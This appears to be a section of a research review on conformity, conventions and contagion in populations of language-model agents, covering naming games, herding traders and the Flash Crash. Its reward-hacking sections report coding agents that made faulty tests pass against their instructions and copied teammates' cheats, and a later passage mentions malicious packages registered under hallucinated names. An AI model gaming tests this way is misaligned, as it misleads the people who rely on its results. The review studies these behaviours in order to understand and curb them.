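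Conformity persists in much newer models, at least on questions with several plausible answers. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six models to fill in a missing word, first alone and then after seeing the answers of invented participants. The models included GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. When ten participants chose a word that the model itself sometimes used, the model picked that word 33 to 73 percentage points more often, depending on the model. When the participants chose a word far from the model's usual meaning, the shift was close to zero.

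This fits the view that conformity competes with bias, so a majority can move an agent between answers it finds acceptable but has little power to move it to one it finds wrong. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest, but did not test, that a group might still lead a model to a distant answer through a series of small, plausible steps. Their experiment also can't locate a tipping threshold or test for two stable states, because both require measuring responses to divided groups, and the participants were always unanimous.

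### Do more capable models conform more?

The claim that AI agents conform to the majority comes mainly from experiments where they choose between meaningless options. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tested groups of fifty agents on such a choice. Groups of GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus agents reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while groups of GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku agents never did. For most models, β, which measures how strongly agents follow the majority, fell as the group grew. The largest group that could realistically agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, and this limit generally rose with a model's MMLU score.

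This pattern may partly reflect how well models read a long list. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement with six models. The reasoning models Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 always followed the majority, even a narrow one, at every group size tested, while β declined with group size for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's decline disappeared when Itkin added the exact tally to the prompt, so its tendency to follow the majority apparently hadn't weakened in larger groups, but it had trouble identifying which side was ahead. Better reading of long lists may also explain why β stayed level or rose slightly in groups of up to 500 in the 2026 experiments, which mostly used newer models.

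On factual questions, by contrast, Hussain and Nielbo found that more accurate models conformed less, with a correlation of −0.64 on MMLU, and that the number of active parameters made no difference. A model that can produce the correct answer on its own has a basis for differing from the majority. It has no such basis when the two options are meaningless, so reading the list more accurately makes it conform more.

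Opinions lie between these cases. De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models tended to have a higher β than smaller ones in the same family, although the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5. They warn that more capable models may therefore have more bistable topics. That would follow if biases stayed the same, but the bias was slightly stronger in the larger Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models and substantially weaker in the larger Qwen2.5 model. Even gpt-5-mini, which the researchers count among the more strongly conforming models, had only about half as many bistable pairs as Gemma 3 27B, presumably because its biases were stronger.

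## Do conventions and rewards for coordination lock in?

The agents in the fifty-agent experiments got no reward for agreeing, but in many tasks agents gain by matching each other. For example, two agents that exchange files have to use the same format, though it may hardly matter which one. A *convention* is a shared choice among options that would work about equally well as long as everyone picks the same one.

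### Why a reward for matching makes any convention self-enforcing

Suppose agents meet in pairs, and each picks word A or word B without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. If a share p of the others use A, an agent can expect

150p − 50 points from A and 150(1 − p) − 50 points from B.

Using A earns more points on average whenever p is above one half, so the response curve of an agent that only wants points is a single step at 50%, much like the step in the weekly meeting. Unanimous use of A is stable, and so is unanimous use of B, because an agent that switches alone loses 50 points instead of gaining 100. The same argument holds for any number of words, so with ten words there are ten stable conventions.

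Without a reward, the existence of a second stable state depends on the model's conformity and bias, which researchers have to measure. With a reward, whoever designs the task sets the strength of the feedback loop. If an agent likes B enough to give up v points for it, it will abandon A when all the others use A only if v is above 150, and the tipping threshold for A moves from ½ to ½ + v/300. For example, an agent that would give up 60 points for B still sticks to A if more than 70% of the others use it.

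This assumes that agents work out the expected points. A language model responds to a prompt and a handful of recent encounters, and its response may depend on the words as well as the points. So we can't tell from the payoffs alone whether every convention holds in practice.

### The naming game, step by step

Researchers study conventions with the *naming game*, in which agents try to agree on a name through many such encounters. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran it with groups of 24 language-model agents. Each encounter goes as follows:

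1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent reads the rules and a record of its last five encounters, which lists its own choice, its partner's choice and the points. The record starts empty.
3. Each agent picks a name from a list that the program reshuffles every time.
4. Both agents gain 100 points for a match or lose 50 for a mismatch.
5. Both add the encounter to their records, and a full record loses its oldest entry.

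No agent sees how popular a name is in the whole group. The prompt describes 100 rounds with a single "Player 2" and doesn't mention a group. This may help explain why agents reacted so strongly to one encounter. With two names available, Llama 3.1 70B agents repeated their first choice 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch.

Groups of each of the four models (Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) came to use a single letter when they had ten to choose from. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed on one letter, as did smaller groups choosing from the whole alphabet.

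Some letters became the convention more often than others. When the choice was between Q and M, fresh agents picked each about half the time, but groups settled on M in all 40 runs for both Llama 3 models, 36 of 40 for Llama 2 and 26 of 40 for Claude. The preference came from how agents reacted to mixed records. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the two letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing the preferences of fresh agents may therefore not help predict which convention a group will adopt.

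Critics objected that the models may be repeating text about such games from their training data, which would make it trivial that an agent sticks to a successful word. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this overlooks the group's behaviour, including biases that single agents lack and the ability of small minorities to tip the group to a new convention. Ashery and colleagues had also found biased conventions when the names were random strings of characters. The objection matters little for lock-in, because a habit that agents learned from training data can keep a population on one convention as firmly as a habit they worked out for themselves.

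### How many committed agents overturn a convention?

A *committed minority* is a group of stubborn agents, which always use the same word. The *critical mass* is the smallest such group that makes everyone else switch. To measure it, Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's record with one letter and then introduced agents committed to the other:

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
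|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |

For Claude and Llama 2, both conventions survived a sizeable minority of committed agents, which is good evidence of two stable states. Llama 3.1 had only one, since a group that started with Q in every record switched to M immediately, even without committed agents.

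Runs that start with empty records can miss a convention that persists once established. Llama 3 groups settled on M in all 40 such runs, but stayed with Q when the researchers filled their records with Q. This doesn't prove that Q was stable, because an agent whose record shows only Q picks Q almost every time, and even an unstable state persists if nothing disturbs it. When the researchers did add a disturbance, a single committed agent among 48 was enough to overturn the convention, so Q was barely stable at best. The Llama 3 figures also rest on only three runs each.

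The critical mass of committed agents can be smaller than the tipping threshold, because committed agents keep influencing the others. In the earlier example with β = 2 and h = 0.1, a committed group of about 10% was enough to push the population across a threshold of 40%. A low critical mass therefore doesn't mean that a brief disturbance of the same size would have a lasting effect.

Ashery and colleagues cite a critical mass of 25% from experiments with people and 10% to 40% from theoretical models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) estimates the critical mass for seven of twelve language models, and none of the estimates falls in its human range of 21% to 25%. In one of its runs, six committed agents in a population of 24 won over all the others in 162 encounters.

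### Which conventions are stable in a large population?

Because running thousands of live agents would be expensive, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated them in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They extracted the probability that each model picks either of two words after every possible record of up to five remembered encounters, 1,365 records in all. Simulated agents then drew their answers from these probabilities. The study covered GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, and used eleven pairs of words on which models are known to be biased, such as "man" and "woman".

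The table also allows a stability test for agents with memory, for which a single response curve doesn't work. Flint and colleagues follow the share x_k of agents that hold each record k:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

Here P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with record i ends up with record k after meeting an agent with record j. Full agreement on a word is a fixed point if agents whose records show only that word always repeat it. Flint and colleagues then calculate the growth rate of the fastest-growing small deviation from this state, which is the largest eigenvalue. If this rate is negative, every small deviation shrinks and the convention is stable. A negative rate corresponds to a gain below 1.

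The sign depends roughly on how many further slips one slip causes. A stray word stays in both the speaker's and the partner's records for five encounters each. The slip spreads if those records lead to more than one further stray word on average, and dies out if they lead to fewer than one.

In most cases, at least one of the two conventions was stable. The preprint of this paper (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) lists the growth rates for each pair. Both conventions were stable in all eleven pairs for GPT-4o and Phi-4 and in eight for QwQ-32B, but in only two for Llama 3.1. Llama agents choosing between "less" and "more" had no stable convention, and large groups kept using both words. So the payoff argument fails for some combinations of model and words, even though the points were the same in every case.

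One of the two Llama pairs is also doubtful. Passaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents with the same tables and found that agreement on "short" rather than "tall" dissolved even without committed agents. The preprint had found this convention barely stable, with a growth rate of −0.07. The preprint's calculation assumes that an agent with a unanimous record never picks the other word, which may not be quite true of Llama.

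### Larger groups hide the second convention

Flint and colleagues also varied the size of the group, always starting from empty records. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and practically all runs with 1,000. In every case where agents could agree, groups above a certain size always settled on the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents for one word pair with Llama to about 10,000 for one with QwQ.

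In a group of three, the first few encounters can fill everyone's record with whichever word happens to match, but in a group of a thousand these chance matches average out, so every run follows nearly the same path to the same word. Flint and colleagues call this word *strong* and the other *weak*. The strong word is not always the one a single agent prefers. Llama agents asked alone preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

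A large population of GPT-4o agents that starts afresh never arrives at the weak convention, but one that already holds it can keep it. In the preprint's calculation for an infinitely large population, both words in every pair are stable. Passaro and colleagues' simulations support this. In a population of 10,000 GPT-4o agents where anyone could meet anyone, overturning the weak convention typically took a committed minority of 10%, compared with 17% for the strong one.

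A developer testing a population could start a thousand agents from scratch a hundred times, see the same outcome every time, and still miss a second stable state. The population might later reach that state through an attack, a faulty update or a set of records copied from another group. A better test also starts the population with each convention already in place and then disturbs it.

The number of stable conventions can also depend on who meets whom. Passaro and colleagues found that Llama agents never settled on either "young" or "old" when any agent could meet any other, but always did when each agent had four fixed partners. When the simulation changed the partners at every encounter, the agents again failed to agree. For two word pairs tested with GPT-4o agents, fixing the partners instead changed which word usually became the convention.

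Most of this evidence comes from one research group, whose studies share tables and a prompt template. The simulations' accuracy also depends on the accuracy of the tables, although Flint and colleagues compared the simulations with live agents in three cases and found close agreement.

### When 3% is enough one way and 63% the other

In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) calculated the critical mass for every pair among eight words for emotions, in both directions. In their most lopsided example, which used agents running on a small DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% was enough to move the population from the sixth word on the list to the fifth, but moving it back took more than 63%. Another pair was much more balanced, at 21% one way and 29% the other.

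By the definition used so far, the fifth and sixth words are both stable conventions, but an operator also needs to know how many committed agents it takes to displace each one. In a population of 1,000, about 30 committed agents could cause the switch. Removing them afterwards would not undo it, and the operator would need more than 630 agents committed to the old word to force the population back.

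Group size makes the label even less informative. The 3% figure applies to large populations, and the threshold can differ in small ones. If it were also 3% in a group of 24, a single stubborn agent would exceed it, since one agent is about 4% of the group. The convention could then survive only a temporary slip.

A convention's stability also depends on which alternative is promoted. The fifth word persisted against a committed group of up to 63% promoting the sixth, but a group of 21% promoting the first displaced it. A claim that a convention is stable should therefore specify the alternative and the size of disturbance the convention survives.

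### Two rewards that compete

All words in the naming game earn the same reward. When options differ in value, the reward for matching competes with other rewards. Cheng Qian tested such a case in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, using Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model than those in the naming-game studies. In each of 18 rounds, 20 agents chose among 16 positions numbered 0 to 15. They earned a reward that was highest at position 12 and fell steadily to zero at position 0. They also earned a bonus for choosing position 0, the target, and a smaller bonus for sharing a position with neighbours.

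Qian combined three sizes of reward with three sizes of target bonus and ran each combination with eight different random seeds. In all 72 runs, the agents bunched together. The variance of their positions over the last twelve rounds was at most 4.85, and its median was zero, compared with 21.25 for agents spread evenly. This alone is weak evidence of feedback, since all twenty agents could have gone to the best-paid position.

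Where they gathered is more informative. In one condition, the reward at position 12 was worth 8.4 points and the bonus at position 0 was worth 6. The table shows the average position over the last twelve rounds for each seed, along with a second set of runs in which Qian raised the target bonus to 6.5:

| Seed | Bonus of 6 | Bonus of 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.96 | 9.91 |
| 1 | 13.00 | 12.86 |
| 2 | 13.00 | 13.00 |
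| 3 | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| 4 | 14.55 | 14.89 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 12.00 |
| 6 | 9.95 | 9.97 |
| 7 | 12.00 | 12.00 |

With a bonus of 6, seven groups gathered at or near the reward peak, and the group with seed 5 gathered at the target. Qian describes this as bistability. The groups at position 13 are perhaps a clearer case of lock-in, though a less dramatic one. With seeds 1 and 2, all twenty agents stayed at 13 in every measured round, although position 12 was worth 0.7 points more. An agent that moved there alone would have gained that but lost at least one point for company.

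Two stable states would produce the split between the target and the peak, but the split doesn't prove that there are two. Each agent had only 18 rounds to move, whereas just past the boundary where a second state disappears, the standard model needed about 44 updates per agent to leave the place where that state had been. There was also some movement in the group at the target, whose average and variance would fit about six of the 240 measured choices falling around position 10. Those could be brief excursions by agents that came back, or the first agents to leave for good.

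It's also unclear whether the payoffs would keep a group at the target. If an agent gets one point in total for sharing a position, it gets 7 points at the target and could get 8.4 by moving to the peak alone. If it gets one point per neighbour, an agent with at least three neighbours at the target does better by staying.

In two other conditions, the reward peak was also worth a third to a half more than the target bonus, and seed 5's group was again the only one to end near the target. The three cases are therefore not independent. The seed may have given that group a different starting arrangement, and bistability predicts that the outcome depends on the start. But each agent also saw the positions under its own scrambled labels. If the seed determined those labels too, the eight groups faced slightly different conditions, which might explain their different end points instead.

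The second set of runs complicates both explanations, because with a bonus of 6.5, the group with seed 5 ended up at the reward peak even though Qian had just made the target more attractive. Chance during the run probably also played a part. Longer runs could distinguish these possibilities by starting the same agents, with the same labels, once at the target and once at the peak.

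## Does copying of cheating, or of market trades, create a second stable state?

Agents gain from using the same word or file format as each other. Copying can also spread without a reward for matching, as when an agent sees a teammate pass a test by cheating or sees other traders sell. In the experiments so far, copied cheating seems to have had one stable state rather than two, because one visible cheat was enough to start the spread and nothing kept an honest team honest. Copied trades can move prices violently, but buyers with a rough idea of what an asset is worth usually bring the price back.

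### One exposure or several

Sociologists call it *simple contagion* when one exposure can be enough to pass something on, as with a cold, and *complex contagion* when people adopt a behavior only after seeing several others do it. Suppose each agent sees fifteen others, and 1% of the population has picked up a habit. About 14% of agents see at least one other with the habit, but only about 1% see two or more. If agents copy after one exposure, the habit spreads from 1% to about 14% in a single round. If they need two, it stays at about 1%, and a habit that starts out rarer than that dies out.

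Simple contagion therefore produces the concave response curve described earlier. Complex contagion produces the S-shaped curve, the only one of the two that readily gives a tipping threshold. An experimenter can distinguish them by varying the number of exposures. In simple contagion, each exposure independently converts an agent with probability p, so k exposures convert it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and each one adds less than the one before. In complex contagion, the second or third exposure adds more than the first.

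### How cheating spread among coding agents

Vaid (2026) varied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 preregistered experiments (with design and analysis fixed beforehand) on 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code for particular test inputs and told them to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, typically by returning the wrong answer that the test required.

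Most experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. Each agent could open a record of what its teammates had submitted in the previous round, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Only 4% of agents cheated when the record held only honest work, compared with 94% when it held at least one accepted cheat.

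In a later experiment, Vaid planted zero to three accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first cheat raised the cheating rate by 41 to 77 percentage points, and the next two together added at most 10, which is the pattern of simple contagion. After the first cheat, gpt-5.6-luna's rate had little room to rise further, but gpt-5.6-terra's had plenty and still rose only slightly after the second and third.

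Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so its response curve is flat at zero and honesty is the only stable state. Related models or other tasks may give different results. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

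The other models seem to have copied partly because the accepted label worked as permission. Among agents working alone with nothing to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. A teammate's cheat also shows other agents how to cheat, and this has an effect even when the cheat is rejected. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) cheated too. In another test, copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

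### A response curve for cheating

The team results allow a rough response curve. Suppose each agent sees the last submissions of fifteen others, as in a team of 16, and every cheat is accepted. Suppose also that an agent cheats with probability 4% if all fifteen were honest and 94% if at least one cheated. If a share x of agents cheated in the last round, the chance that none of the fifteen did is (1 − x)^15, so

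next x = 0.94 − 0.90(1 − x)^15.

This curve starts at 4%, above the diagonal. It climbs with an initial slope of 13.5, then flattens, and crosses the diagonal only once, near 94%, where the gain is almost zero. In a large population that starts out honest, 4% of agents would cheat in the first round, 45% in the second and 94% in the third.

A single team of 16 agents can stay honest for a while by chance. The probability that none of them cheats in a given round is 0.96^16, or about 0.52, so an honest team gets its first cheat after about two rounds on average. About 14 of the other 15 agents copy it in the next round. The team is then very unlikely to become honest again, because all 16 agents would have to turn honest at the same time, which has a probability of 0.06^16, or about 3 × 10^-20.

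An honest team is in a transient state and moves towards cheating. Wiping the record would therefore restore honesty for a couple of rounds at best, and probably less. In Vaid's teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. At that rate, a team of 16 gets through a round without any cheating about once in 600 attempts.

The curve assumes that all problems are equally tempting to cheat on, that agents choose independently once they have read the record, and that they remember nothing else. The first assumption is doubtful, because the 4% and the 94% appear to come from the live teams, where cheats turned up more often on problems that were easy to cheat on. If so, the 4% is too low for a typical problem. The experiment with planted cheats avoids this bias, because Vaid chose what each agent saw. Its figures give a higher starting point for all three models and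 an equally concave shape, so the conclusion that there is a single stable state still holds, though the 0.52 may be wrong.

Remembering an accepted cheat also makes agents more likely to cheat, at least within a conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Replacing the agents would therefore remove most of this carry-over, but not the 32% rate of cheating that occurs without it.

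### What would make honesty stable

Requiring more than one exposure would help less than one might expect. Suppose agents still cheat 4% of the time unprompted, but copy only after seeing a certain number of accepted cheats in the same round. The table shows what follows for a large population in which each agent sees fifteen others, and for an isolated team of 16:

| Cheats an agent must see | Stable states in a large population | Average rounds before an honest team tips |
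|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 2 |
| 2 | 94% | 8 |
| 3 | 94% | 41 |
| 4 | 4% and 94% | 316 |

If agents must see two or three cheats before copying, enough of them still see that many unprompted cheats for the share to keep rising. The curve dips below the diagonal only when the requirement reaches four, which creates a mostly honest stable state and a tipping threshold at about 11%. If no agents cheated unprompted, a requirement of two would be enough, although the threshold would be only about 1%.

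Warnings are a more practical way to stop cheating from spreading. Vaid showed agents an unlabelled record of six teammates, one of whom had cheated, and varied how many honest teammates posted a warning in a chat that named the faulty test and the rule. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. With one warning 12 did, and with two only 2 did. If six others see each cheat, it leads to about 4.6 further cheats without a warning, 0.9 with one and 0.15 with two. When each cheat leads to fewer than one more, cheating dies out, as a stray word does in the naming game.

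Warnings might even produce two stable states. If honest agents post them, an honest majority would post enough to suppress occasional cheating, but a cheating majority would leave few agents to post them, so cheating could persist. Cheating and warnings would each reduce the other, forming a self-reinforcing loop. Nobody seems to have tested whether a team that already cheats would keep cheating while its few honest members protest.

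Warnings also work better before the record labels a cheat as accepted. After the same warning, 82% of agents still cheated when the cheat was labelled as accepted, compared with 20% when it was unlabelled. Rejecting cheats lowers the level of cheating, but rejection alone doesn't create an honest stable state either. If each agent that sees a rejected cheat copies it 34% of the time, a cheat visible to fifteen others leads to about five more. An operator could instead keep rejected cheats out of the record so that other agents don't see them. Vaid names this as a question for future work.

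### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

The largest experiment tested whether one cheat can spread through an organisation where no agent sees all the others. Vaid built twelve networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code.

On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat and 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds.

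The same kind of curve reproduces this growth fairly well. A quarter of the agents were planted and honest, so a neighbour cheats with probability of about 0.75x, which gives

next x = 0.44 − 0.42(1 − 0.75x)^6.

Starting from 11%, the formula gives 19%, 27% and 33%, and the share would level off just below 40%. The agreement with the observed 30% suggests that the networks were still approaching a single stable state when the experiment stopped, but it is not an independent test because the 44% and the 2% come from the same networks.

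Vaid also compared random networks with clustered ones, where an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. Clustering usually helps complex contagion, because neighbours who see the same cheats can reinforce each other, while simple contagion spreads faster through links to distant parts of the network. Cheating reached 34% in random networks and 26% in clustered ones, which is the direction expected for simple contagion, but Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect a difference.

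On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The response curve there was apparently flat near zero, so honesty was stable. Perhaps the cheat was harder to write, or the faulty test looked less like something to work around. Since both problems used the same model, the spread of cheating on the first can't be a fixed property of that model. An average over many problems may hide some where cheating takes over and others where it never starts.

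### Why information cascades break easily

A coding agent that copies a cheat may learn nothing about whether cheating is right. In other cases, copying is a sensible way to use what others know. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an *informational cascade* as a situation in which a person who has seen others act does best to copy them, regardless of his or her own information.

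Suppose people choose in turn between A and B, and each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) sets out the steps. The first person follows their own signal. The second does too, because a contrary signal would only cancel out the first, and people break ties by following their own signal. If both chose A, the third person can infer two signals for A, which their own signal can't outweigh, so they choose A regardless. That choice reveals nothing about the third person's signal, so the fourth person is in the same position, as is everyone after them. If the first two people choose differently, their signals cancel out and the process starts again.

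When signals are 70% accurate, about 16% of these cascades settle on the wrong option. Two populations facing the same question can therefore unanimously settle on opposite options, which looks like two stable states.

But even if a thousand people have chosen A, their choices provide only two signals' worth of evidence for it. Suppose someone then publishes a test result in favour of B that is as reliable as one private signal. The net evidence for A falls to one signal, so the next person whose own signal favours B has equal evidence for both and chooses B. Ohio State University's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, a set of lecture notes on the 1992 paper, mentions eating oat bran and drinking red wine as behaviour that a little new public information can shift.

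In a cascade, nothing returns the public belief to its earlier value after a disturbance, either. *Steering the Herd* (2025) describes a cascade as an absorbing state, because choices no longer reveal private signals and so the public belief stops changing. If outside evidence shifts the belief slightly, it stays at the new value, like a ball on flat ground rather than in a valley, and more evidence can move it to the edge of the range that sustains the cascade.

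This holds for people who work out how little they can learn from a long run of other people's choices. The language-model agents in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments responded to the size of the majority, so a large herd of such agents may be harder to break up than the theory suggests.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. The researchers used 13 language models to repeat the Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among unknown songs while seeing how often others had downloaded them. Each agent chose four of 48 song titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. For each model, there were sixteen separate "worlds" of 720 agents who saw the running count of recommendations, and one larger world without counts. In half of the sixteen, the most recommended titles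 were also listed first.

The worlds diverged even though they had the same songs and models. In all 13 models, when popular songs came first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later share better than its appeal in the world without counts did. Human herds had tended to correct themselves. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, choices in the second half matched the songs' independent appeal better than choices in the first half did. With language models, the match sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, and the average change was close to zero when popular songs came first. More capable models strayed less from their independent choices, but they didn't reliably correct themselves.

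The different outcomes would fit many alternative stable states, one for each early favourite. They would also fit a slow return that was still incomplete after 720 agents, and Hashemi and colleagues say their results don't rule out correction over longer runs. The comparison with humans is also loose, because people listened to the songs and could sample as many as they liked.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

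Markets differ from song charts because when many people buy an asset, its price rises and the next purchase becomes less attractive. Romano reports in *Informational cascades in financial economics* that cascades are therefore rare in models where prices adjust continuously to trades. Self-reinforcing price moves can still happen for other reasons, as in the well-documented Flash Crash.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reconstructs the crash from records of individual trades in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. By 2:45, the contract's price had fallen 5.1%.

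Several loops reinforced the fall. High-frequency traders, who hold positions for seconds or minutes, bought some of the contracts and sold them on, often to each other. In the 14 seconds before the low point, they traded over 27,000 contracts while their combined holdings changed by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, and a program that sells a fixed share of volume sells faster when volume rises. Meanwhile, slower traders who normally buy in a falling market withdrew. At the bottom, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

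At 2:45:28, the exchange's safety mechanism stopped trading for five seconds. According to FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting Joint Advisory Committee*, such a pause lets new orders arrive and meet the waiting automatic sell orders. The price then steadied and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes, almost back to where it had started.

Selling continued during the recovery, but buying caught up with it. Kirilenko and colleagues found that traders who were reducing their holdings that day sold a net 83,599 contracts during the fall and 110,177 during the recovery. Traders who were building up holdings bought a net 49,665 contracts during the fall and 110,369 during the recovery, as low prices drew them in. The pause broke the fast loop and gave these buyers time to act. A single event can't show how much the pause and the low prices each contributed, but together they explain why the crashed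 price was transient. Strong feedback supported that price, but it was also low enough to give people who still had an idea of the value a reason to buy.

A simulation by Novotny (2026), in *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III*, shows what happens without such people. Traders place their buy and sell orders around a reference price,

reference = φ × value + (1 − φ) × current price,

where φ is the strength of the anchor to value. Some other traders follow the recent trend, and some have borrowed to buy and must sell if the price drops too far. With a full anchor (φ = 1), a large outside sale triggered 89 forced sales while it lasted and none afterwards, and the price recovered. With no anchor and heavy borrowing, forced sales continued throughout the run without any outside shock, and one side of the market was empty 66% of the time.

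Even this isn't evidence of two stable states. The lasting crisis appeared because Novotny changed the conditions, and it started without a push. The chance of a crisis rose smoothly as the anchor weakened, and longer runs revealed no hidden tipping point. Bistability would require a single anchor strength at which both calm and crashed markets stay as they are.

### Do language-model traders herd?

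Language models herded less than people in a controlled test. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated an experiment first run with 32 finance professionals. Traders decide whether to buy or sell an asset after seeing its price, earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, acted on their private signal in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. When the models ignored their signal, they traded against the crowd.

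The models' stated reasoning suggests why. After a history of mostly purchases, with the price at 62, Claude 3.7 Sonnet said it would sell if it received a bad signal, because that signal alone implied a value of 30. Taking the earlier trades into account would have given a value of 83, so buying with the crowd was the profitable choice. If agents ignore each other's trades, copying can't create a feedback loop. But whether they ignore them depends on their instructions. In slides that Hansen and Lee presented in 2026, agents prompted to make optimal decisions followed the crowd against their own signal in 47% of cases.

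Agents trading real money did make the same trades at about the same time. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes a 21-day tournament in which user-configured agents, all running on one Qwen3 model, traded 12 crypto tokens. On the third day, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. The agents couldn't message each other, but each purchase raised the trading volume and price trend that later agents saw. The paper also reports 3,878 episodes in which at least ten accounts sold the same token within ten minutes.

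These bursts aren't a stable state. For 92.9% of trades, some agents bought and others sold the same token within the same five-minute window, because users had given them different settings and holdings. It's also unclear how much of the bunching came from copying, since agents with the same model, similar prompts and the same market data might have bought together without copying each other.

Simulated markets have given similar results. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), prices in markets made up only of language-model traders rose above the asset's value but fell again within 20 rounds, so the rise was transient. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) found that replacing random traders with language models brought prices closer to value. When every agent read the same commentary falsely describing the asset as overvalued, the average pricing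 error rose to five to seven times its baseline. The commentary was repeated every round, so it could have caused the error without any feedback between traders. Stopping the commentary halfway through would show whether the price recovers.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents move together more when markets are under stress, which is when the Flash Crash loops were strongest. If the agents do, a response curve measured in a calm market would understate the gain when a crash begins.

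## What do shared base models add?

A shop's customer-service agent and a bank's coding agent may run on the same base model. This is a form of *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Monoculture can do great damage, but agents that fail together can also recover together. It matters for stable states because it changes the strength of feedback loops, though it isn't one itself.

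### Failing together without a loop

Coding models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register a malicious package under one of these invented names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) lists 104 invented names that all five of the frontier models it tested produced, so one attacker could reach users of all five. But an agent that installs the fake package doesn't make other agents more likely to install it. The response curve is therefore flat, with a gain of zero, and the population has only one stable state. The attack ends for all users once the package registry deletes the package.

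The same is true of a hiring simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), where 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, around 20% got none, because the models tended to reject the same people. This is a serious harm, but no firm's ranking depended on another's, so the exclusion would end as soon as the firms changed their method.

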